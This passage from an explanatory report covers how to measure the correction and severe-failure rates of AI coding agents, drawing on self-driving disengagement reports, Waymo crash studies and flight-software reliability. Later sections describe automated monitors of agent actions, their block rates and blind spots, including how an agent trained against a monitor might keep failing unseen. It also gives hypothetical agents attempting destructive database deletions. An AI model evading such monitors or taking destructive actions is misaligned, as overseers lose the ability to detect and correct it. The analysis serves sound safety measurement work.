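One agent's task mix can also change from month to month. Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. Over seven months, debugging fell from 33% to 19% of sessions. Operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%.

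Suppose sessions spent fixing code need 0.6 corrections on average and all others need 0.3. If the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from about a third to about a fifth, the overall rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.36 corrections per session, even if the agent had not improved.

Separating the kinds of work would remove that effect, but the work within each kind also changed. The estimated freelance price of a session rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. If more valuable tasks are harder, agents could have improved at fixing bugs even if their correction rate stayed the same.

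Anthropic faced the same problem when it compared users with different levels of expertise. It compared only sessions that matched on kind of work, band of estimated value, month, subject, and whether the user had a software-related occupation. After this adjustment, 15% of novice sessions ended in verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher.

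Matching on five characteristics takes a lot of data. With five value bands and ten subjects (both numbers invented), there would be $9 \times 5 \times 7 \times 10 \times 2 = 6{,}300$ combinations. Anthropic's 400,000 sessions would average about 63 per combination, while Agent A's log would have one task for every six combinations.

A language model assigns the categories, including the user's expertise, from the transcripts. Its expertise rating depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so using that rating to test whether experts correct the agent more often would be partly circular.

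Anthropic also warns against comparing only the sessions that ran into trouble. Experts have fewer such sessions, but the average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the lowest expertise level to the highest, apparently because novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. Similarly, if a team measured how quickly agents A and C recovered after a correction, the better agent's corrections would probably come from harder tasks.

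### Missing and misleading categories

Standardisation cannot supply a rate for work that an agent never did. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Claude Code had no pull requests for automated build and test pipelines. Its 92.3% acceptance rate for documentation was the highest of the five agents, but it came from only 13 pull requests, 12 of them accepted, so the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 99%. The analyst can merge similar task types or limit the comparison to types that both agents did. A regression will produce a rate for the missing type, but only by assuming that the pattern from other types also applies to it.

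The lack of comparable cases can be hard to see in a regression with many variables. When Yu, Liu and Zhang added information about the agent, repository and workflow to a model of merging, the odds ratio for the co-author line went from 0.34 to 4.22. In a second analysis, they estimated each pull request's chance of having the line and dropped those below 1% or above 99%, since these had almost no counterparts. This removed about half of the data. In the remaining data, the difference was −1.3 points, with an interval of −5.6 to +2.6. Stricter limits gave small positive estimates that were also compatible with zero. The two analyses adjusted for different sets of variables, so the loss of data may not explain the whole disagreement, but the large odds ratio is not dependable.

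Unrecorded difficulty is a more serious threat. Keiding and Clayton retell a Danish example from 1882, in which Harald Westergaard examined the deaths of 341 doctors. He would have expected 301 deaths at national death rates, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, he expected 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. Nobody could have found the mistake without a record of where the doctors lived.

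Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This check is useful, but it covers only recorded characteristics. Suppose that A and C are equally good and both need corrections on 10% of routine long tasks and 30% of tricky ones. If 60% of A's long tasks were tricky and only 25% of C's, their rates would be 22% and 15%. C's entire advantage on long tasks could come from a distinction that the log doesn't contain. A team should ask whether such a large difference in the share of tricky tasks is plausible, given how people choose between the agents.

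People often choose which agent gets a task based on trust. If they give their trickiest tasks to C because it has done well, the adjusted comparison will understate its advantage. The same habit can hide an agent's improvement over time. METR notes that people mostly use AI for tasks where they expect it to succeed, so as their confidence grows, harder tasks enter the log. Pinna and colleagues observed something similar with Devin, whose acceptance rate rose while its share of work on new features grew by 9.8 points.

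The rule for including tasks can also change how agents rank. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) used 33,596 pull requests, and Copilot had the lowest merge rates of the five agents. Pinna and colleagues started from the same collection but kept only closed pull requests that came from repositories with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. In this subset, Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0%, higher than Devin's 61.6%. One likely reason is that the filter removed many of Copilot's unfinished drafts. A team that leaves abandoned tasks out of its log could change its agents' ranking in the same way.

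### Categories that the agent can change

Adding variables to an adjustment can also make it worse. In a 1951 paper, Simpson imagined a baby playing with a pack of cards and dirtying the red cards and the court cards most. Among equally dirty cards, colour and rank would appear related, though in a full pack they are not. Keiding and Clayton conclude that an analyst may adjust for causes but not for effects.

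Many of the characteristics in an agent's log are effects of how the agent performed. Suppose the team classifies tasks by how long the agent actually ran, and A's failures made 12 of its 16 corrected short tasks run long enough to count as long. A's rate on tasks classified as short would drop from 2% to 0.5%, which would make A look three times as reliable as C on those tasks.

The number of commits in a pull request has the same weakness. Yu, Wang and colleagues conclude that no agent shows a clear benefit from co-authorship once they control for the repository and the structure of the pull request. But a person who steps in to improve an agent's work may add commits, so controlling for commits could remove part of the benefit the study set out to measure.

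Even the fall in debugging sessions on Claude Code has two possible explanations. Users may have brought fewer old bugs, in which case a fair comparison between months should adjust for the change. Or the agent may have introduced fewer new bugs, so users returned less often for repairs, and adjusting would remove a real improvement. Setting the categories before the agent starts avoids most such problems, but here the team would also have to record whether the agent caused the bug.

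### Random assignment and shared tasks

No adjustment can make a comparison valid if the agents hardly ever did the same kind of work, or if people chose between them for reasons nobody recorded. The team then has to control which agent gets which tasks.

One way to compare the agents is to assign each task to one of them at random after the user submits it. Apart from chance differences, both agents then receive the same mix of tasks, including difficulty that nobody knows how to measure, so the team can compare their overall rates directly. If half of the tasks were long, A's expected rate would be 12% and C's 8.25%. The team would then need about 1,140 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

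The team should count each task under the agent it was first assigned to, even if users move hard tasks from A to C, and record each move as an intervention. It should also hide the agent's name where possible, because a supervisor who trusts C may wait longer before stepping in. One agent's edits to the codebase can affect the other's next task, so the team may have to assign whole projects instead of single tasks. The margin of error then has to allow for clustering by project.

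Alternation can come close to random choice. In a Danish trial published in 1898, a hospital gave serum to the diphtheria patients who arrived on one day and not to those who arrived on the next. A company could alternate its agents by day in the same way, provided that users don't know the schedule. Users who knew it might save their difficult tasks for C.

The other way is to give both agents the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models on the same two benchmarks and repeated each task several times. A shared set removes differences in task mix and allows a paired analysis. It also provides the common tasks an item-response model needs, so a modest shared set can help an analyst interpret a much larger log.

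The usefulness of a shared set depends on its tasks and its test environment. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which reports results from the same project, found that an agent's reliability on customer-service tasks did not predict its reliability on open-ended ones. An audit of the project's software for GAIA, the benchmark with open-ended tasks, found several ways for agents to access the answers, including copies of the benchmark online. Agents had also failed every task that required one type of spreadsheet file because the environment lacked a piece of software.

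A company can reduce these problems by building the set from its own recent work. It could draw a random sample of past tasks, restore the files to their state before each task, and run both agents on the sample under the same counting rule. The sample should include tasks that people chose to do themselves, because a log of delegated work contains no evidence about those. Reviewers who don't know which agent did the work would then judge which corrections were required.

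## Disengagements per mile in self-driving cars

California has one of the longest public records of an intervention rate. Starting in 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their *disengagements*, the times when a car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. The companies also reported their miles, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile. But the figures couldn't show which company had the best cars, and California replaced them in April 2026.

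### What companies had to report

The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered deactivations after a failure of the technology and deactivations because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. It did not cover routine takeovers, such as taking over to park for lunch. A takeover for safety is close to a required correction and calls for the same judgement about whether it was needed.

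Each annual report covered December to November and gave each car's autonomous miles for every month. For each disengagement, it listed the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads or in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service.

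### Miles per disengagement, 2017 to 2025

Test miles grew from about 500,000 in the 2017 reporting year to 2.05 million in 2018 (California DMV, 2019), and to more than 9 million in 2025. The table shows some of the published rates. The 2017 figures for Nissan and Zoox come from The Robot Report, and Waymo's first two figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The 2019 figures come from Claims Journal (2020), which also reported the growth rate used to calculate Cruise's 2018 figure. The 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The last two rows come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

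| Year to November | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo 5,600; Nissan 208; Zoox 160 |
| 2018 | Waymo 11,000; Cruise about 5,200 |
| 2019 | Waymo 13,219; Cruise 12,221; Zoox about 1,700; Apple 118 |
| 2020 | Waymo 29,945; Cruise 28,520 |
| 2024 | Nuro 2,044 |
| 2025 | Zoox 60,682; Waymo 19,234; Nuro 646 |

Journalists and campaigners used these figures to rank companies. Crowe called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compared Nuro's 646 miles with the figures for Waymo and Zoox to argue that Uber should not put robotaxis with Nuro's technology on the road.

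Companies used the figures when it suited them. In early 2019, Waymo reported on its blog that it had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. A year later, it wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver". Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", although his company's own figure had risen by 134% in 2019. In its 2019 announcement, the DMV described the reports as "not intended to compare one company with another".

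### Why the figures could not rank companies

Chance doesn't explain the gaps between companies' disengagement rates. In 2025, Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.21 million miles and Waymo had 174 in 3.35 million, so Zoox drove 3.2 times as far per disengagement. If disengagements are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is 2.0 to 5.0. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's earlier reports required roughly twice this variance. Doubling it here widens the interval to 1.6 to 6.1. Both intervals exclude 1, but the difference may have little to do with the quality of the cars.

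Companies tested on different kinds of roads. In 2017, more than 125,000 of Cruise's 131,676 miles were in San Francisco, according to Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*. Other companies also tested in suburbs and on freeways, where drivers usually need to step in less often. Cruise drove 26% of California's autonomous miles that year but was involved in 21 of the state's 27 reported crashes. In two months it reported more crashes than disengagements, so a low disengagement count did not prove that the driving was uneventful.

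Companies also had different rules for their safety drivers. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report fewer miles per disengagement than one that tells them to wait. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive told Claims Journal that policymakers should spell out when a driver should take control. The definition also left companies some discretion over what to report, so some might disclose an event that others left out. Engineers sometimes disengaged a car on purpose to check how the system behaved.

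The measure could also change how companies tested. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, said that judging a company by its rate creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers may hesitate to switch on autonomous mode in a difficult spot. Engineers would learn the most from those miles.

A company could report no disengagements because it drove very little. In 2019, Tesla reported one 12-mile trip and no disengagements. By the rule of three, the 95% confidence interval for that trip includes rates as high as one disengagement every four miles.

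Waymo's figures show that disengagements per mile became a misleading measure as cars improved. Waymo drove 36% fewer miles per disengagement in 2025 than in 2020, yet it reports driving about 119 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by March 2026. The 2025 rate excluded miles driven under deployment permits, so it left out much of the driving that Waymo considered ready for customers. It covered only 3.35 million test miles, which may well have been harder to drive.

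### The case for keeping the reports

Despite these faults, Claims Journal described the reports in 2020 as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others were "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

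Researchers have found those explanations useful. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the reports to study the limits of automated driving systems. A regulator could also reasonably use the reports to ask a company about its progress. For example, Nuro's rate tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles to 244 in 157,561. The increase is far too large to be chance if the disengagements were independent, but new vehicles or harder routes could explain it.

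A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars and so kept commercial miles in the record. The DMV's February 2026 announcement still listed those cars as exempt.

### What replaced the old count

The California DMV opened its draft rules for comment in April 2025, revised them twice, and announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department removed disengagement reporting because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, "it did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had asked for a count of system failures instead, to avoid reporting routine deactivations. The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's wording was narrower. Some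 of the unhelpful reports it wanted to eliminate may therefore have come from how companies applied the rule.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new reports for test vehicles.

| Report | What companies record |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in traffic and somebody has to get it moving |
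| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Police notices | An officer alleges a traffic violation |
| Crashes | The same report that the company sends to the federal regulator |
| Miles | Each car's autonomous miles, split between supervised and driverless testing |

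Companies file the failure, immobilisation, braking and mileage reports monthly. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if the period started on the day of approval. The department's February announcement proposed collecting reports of system failures, immobilisations and miles from deployed cars, so the new reports should cover much of the commercial driving missing from the old record.

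The new rule closes a loophole by requiring companies to report every takeover after a system failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. But companies still have to decide what counts as a failure. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company could classify the takeover as a response to a failure or as a precaution. Hard braking is much less open to interpretation because the car's instruments measure it.

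### Crashes once the driver is gone

When a car has no safety driver, researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. They have to use the same places, because a crash is more likely on some streets than on others. If $m_c$ is the number of driverless miles in city $c$, $h_c$ the human crash rate there and $O$ the number of crashes the driverless cars had, then

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{O}{\sum_c m_c h_c}$$

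This is indirect standardisation, with cities instead of task types. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets. People generally crash less often per mile on freeways, so these benchmarks are fair only for miles driven on similar streets.

Crash reporting also differs, since companies must report any physical contact to the federal government, while people often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. An analyst can raise the human count to allow for unreported crashes, or remove minor crashes from the company's count. Kusano and colleagues (2024) took the first approach for 7.1 million Waymo miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), they corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting, and found that Waymo vehicles had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported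 injury than human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, took the second approach. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers used the federal reports to decide which crashes met that standard, and only 22% of 736 crashes from all companies did, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

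At these rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over the study's roughly 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had 203. Sampling error alone gives an interval of 60 to 76% for the reduction. The result depends at least as much on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 53%.

The difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate also varied by city. Its cars crashed 76% less often than people did in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. Austin was the exception, with a Waymo rate 4% above the human one, though the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable.

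### Waymo's latest figures and their critics

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles driven up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, regardless of fault. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

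Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. If the human benchmark were exactly right, sampling error would put the reduction between 79 and 84%, so any serious doubt is about the benchmark.

Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 47 fewer than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. In Atlanta, Waymo puts the expected number over 5.4 million miles at only 1.2, so a driver with average human risk would have a 30% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash.

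The figures come from Waymo itself, although the IIHS study points the same way. IIHS still depended on mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to publish their mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said that current data collection "isn't good enough" for monitoring driverless cars as their numbers grow. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for all companies that file federal reports. Such a comparison can show that a smaller share of one company's crashes happen at intersections, but it can't show how often that company's cars crash.

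In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The article also reports that injury counts leave out most of the 797 crashes, under the federal definition, that Waymo's cars had in six months.

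Other critics say that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data provide partial evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers in the same areas and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars.

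### How often do driverless cars ask for help?

A driverless car may still get help from a person. Under the new California rules, a *remote assistant* can give the car information or advice in situations it can't handle, while a *remote driver* steers or brakes. The crash figures therefore describe the cars with any help they received. A car might avoid some crashes by requesting help often, just as a coding agent that keeps asking questions gives its user fewer reasons to interrupt.

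There seems to be no regularly published rate of remote assistance comparable to miles per disengagement. California now requires companies to describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants must be available, but the new reports that the DMV lists don't include a count of requests. Companies must state in immobilisation reports whether a remote assistant tried to get the car moving. These reports will therefore show some cases where advice failed ("failures" in chip-factory terms), but not the requests that an assistant resolved before the car became stuck ("assists").

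### What carries over to software agents

A mile is the same length for every driver, and driving faster doesn't change the number of miles in a trip. Even so, analysts had to adjust disengagement rates per mile for place, road type and reporting habits. Tasks vary in size, so a team that compares agents by task should expect to need at least as much adjustment.

An agent's log can easily have the same gap as Waymo's record. Suppose a company stops supervising Agent A's 800 short tasks because only 16 needed a correction. The supervised log then holds only the 200 long tasks, with 44 corrections, and the rate rises from 6% to 22% although the agent hasn't changed. The company should keep the unsupervised tasks in its records and report their outcomes separately.

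California's new rule on simulations is also worth copying. A team that tests whether an agent would have recovered without help should record the intervention first and add the test result afterwards. If the team deletes interventions it judged unnecessary, nobody can check that judgement.

The human benchmark is harder to copy, because IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving, but few companies know how often their employees' work needs correction. A company that starts measuring this will undercount small human mistakes, much as scraped bumpers go unreported, because colleagues fix them without recording them while software logs everything an agent does. The comparison would be fairer if it counted only mistakes that would matter whoever made them, such as a release that the team had to withdraw.

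California expects a test driver to watch the road and be able to take over immediately, so nearly every supervised mile counts as exposure, but a user may leave a coding agent alone for an hour and read only its final report. People usually notice a crash when it happens, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months. A month without reported mistakes from an unsupervised agent is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable, unless somebody has inspected a random sample of its work.

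## Failures too rare to count

A log like Agent A's is good for measuring common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones that cost far more. Suppose that each mistake behind its 60 corrections costs $50 to fix, and that once in 10,000 tasks the agent destroys a customer's data at a cost of $1 million (all invented figures). Over 1,000 tasks, the common mistakes would cost $3,000 and the data losses would cost $100,000 on average. But about 90% of logs of that length would contain no data loss.

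The overall rate can also improve while the worst failures become more frequent. If a new version cut the correction rate from 6% to 3% but made data loss ten times as likely, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no data loss in the next 1,000 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their separate safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. But low-severity violations in 4% of tasks lower this score as much as high-severity violations in 1%. A team therefore needs a separate rate for severe failures, with exposure limited to the actions that could cause them. If none of Agent A's 500 deletions destroyed anything irreplaceable,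 the upper bound on that rate is 0.6% per deletion.

### How many miles would bound a death rate?

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three. With a chance of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ of a death in each mile, the probability of $n$ miles without a death falls to 5% when

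$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. The injury rate is much easier to bound because human drivers cause 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

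Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Its figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from the binomial distribution, and it makes little difference with 96 deaths, where the exact margin is −19% to +22% instead of ±20%.

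Waymo's 270 million driverless miles could support a bound like RAND's only if those miles had included no deaths and the cars had stayed essentially the same throughout.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades earlier with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for it to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

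A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't bring the target within reach of testing. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so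 later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

A perfect record also supports only a modest forecast. If the hazard is constant and an observer has no prior knowledge of it, Littlewood and Strigini show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

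None of this rules out building extremely reliable software. Telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from very many switches in use. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. He is concerned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability.

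### Are 720,000 agent-hours a day enough?

Companies can run thousands of AI agents at once, which may seem to avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of exception. If a system handles one input a month in use but engineers can test ten a second, the expected test time for their flight target falls from over a million years to 16 days.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is about 720,000 agent-hours a day. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe failures, assuming that none occurred, that the hours were independent, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

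| Period without a severe failure | Agent-hours | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 720,000 | 1 in 240,000 hours |
| 4.2 days | 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 6 weeks | 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 11.4 years | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

The first three rows would be impressive for most office work. But an agent rarely stays the same long enough to demonstrate a much lower failure rate. If a company replaces its model every six weeks and doesn't count the old model's record toward the new one's, it can never demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10 million hours. Daily changes to a shared prompt would keep it in the first row.

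The hours are also far from independent. Thirty thousand agents running for four days still cover only four days of calendar time. If a security certificate expires once a year and its expiry leads agents to overwrite good files, a four-day test will probably miss the problem, and thousands of agents could make the same mistake when the certificate expires. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

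Most seriously, nobody checks most of the outcomes. Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. At Anthropic, an automated monitor examines every action before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. These figures don't establish how many severe failures the automated checks miss.

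If the checks detect a share $d$ of severe failures, the upper bound after $T$ hours without a detected failure is

$$\frac{3}{d\,T}$$

If the monitor detects only a fraction $d = 10\%$ of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3 million hours with no detected failures rises from 1 in a million hours to 1 in 100,000. A team can estimate $d$ by planting simulated failures, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure it planted. An agent and a monitor with similar training may also overlook the same problems, so $d$ could be close to zero for the failures the agent itself misses.

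Even well-checked hours from one company might not represent another company's use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Anthropic's figures are for research and engineering work, so they would be weak evidence about an agent that handles insurance claims.

### Near misses and other precursors

When severe failures are too rare to count, a team can count their *precursors*, which are more frequent events that often come before them. A blocked attempt to delete a production database is one example, and also a near miss. The calculation splits the severe failure into two parts:

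$$P(\text{severe failure}) = P(\text{precursor}) \times P(\text{severe failure} \mid \text{precursor})$$

Suppose an agent makes 20 such attempts in 100,000 tasks and the safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. The estimated rate of lost databases is then 1 in 5 million tasks. Showing directly that the rate was no higher would take 15 million tasks without a loss.

The estimate is valid only if the safeguard's failure rate applies to the attempts this agent makes. If the team measured that rate on randomly chosen deletions, the safeguard may fail much more often on the deceptive cases that misled the agent. Butler and Finelli examine the same assumption in flight systems that run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs, the system runs once a second, and the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure in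 an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are intrinsically harder, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

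Precursors can mislead even without a safeguard, because their ratio to severe failures may change. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer serious ones. An analyst who had applied the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would have predicted 3.6 times too many serious crashes for Waymo. That error overstated the risk, but a change in the ratio could also lead an analyst to understate it. If developers train an agent to avoid whatever its monitor blocks, the count of blocked actions could fall sharply while the actions the monitor misses stay as common as before.

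Some severe failures may have no frequent precursor. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Stress tests weighted by real use

Another approach is to test the agent mostly in dangerous situations and then correct for how rare they are in practice. This correction is called *importance weighting*. For $N$ tests, the estimated rate in real use is

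$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,y_i$$

where $s_i$ is the situation in test $i$, $u$ is its share of real tasks, $q$ is its share of the tests, and $y_i$ is 1 if the test ended in a severe failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one real task in 10,000 combines an ambiguous request with permission to change a live database. A team runs 2,000 tests, half with this combination and half with ordinary tasks. The agent fails 10 times, always on tests with the combination. Each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated rate is one severe failure per million tasks. The team would have needed about 10 million real tasks to see 10 failures.

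Even with no failures in 1,000 ordinary tests, the true failure rate on ordinary tasks could still be as high as 0.3%. Ordinary tasks make up nearly all real use, so the upper bound on the overall rate is also about 0.3%, or 3,000 times the estimate. To claim a rate close to one in a million, the team has to assume that severe failures hardly ever happen outside the situations it listed as dangerous. It also has to know how common those situations are. If their true share is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

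Pan and colleagues apply a related engineering method, accelerated testing, to AI, using altered queries and deliberately inserted errors as stress. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software. A mechanical part that survives a heavy load will normally survive a lighter one, but software fails on particular combinations of events, and there may be no way to rank these from light to heavy. They think stress testing is better for finding bugs than for estimating how often a system fails.

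### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses a model's riskiest queries to predict behaviour that hasn't yet appeared. It estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these highest values grow predictably as the number of queries increases. In one example, the paper takes 1,000 queries, measures how elicitation probability grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and extrapolates to the top 0.001%, a level that a deployment with 100,000 queries would reach.

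The invented numbers below show how such a forecast works in its simplest form.

| Position among queries | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1 in 1,000 | 27 in 1,000 |

From the first row to the second, the probability grows tenfold in the first set and thirtyfold in the second, and each forecast multiplies by the same factor twice more. The top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query, and making that query three times as risky raises the forecast by a factor of 27. Using more of the top queries would steady the forecast, but the extra queries are further from the extreme that the forecast is meant to predict.

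Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts can be sensitive to the evaluation set and that the actual risk in a deployment also varies by chance. Their method assumes that the evaluation queries resemble deployment queries and that the pattern continues beyond the observed range. A new kind of request, or a tool absent from the test, could make either assumption false.

Researchers can check a forecast for 100,000 queries by running that many, but they can't check forecasts for far larger deployments this way. Butler and Finelli found the same limit for models of software reliability. Feasible experiments can show that such a model is wrong, but not that it is right at failure rates too low to observe.

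### Conservative Bayesian inference

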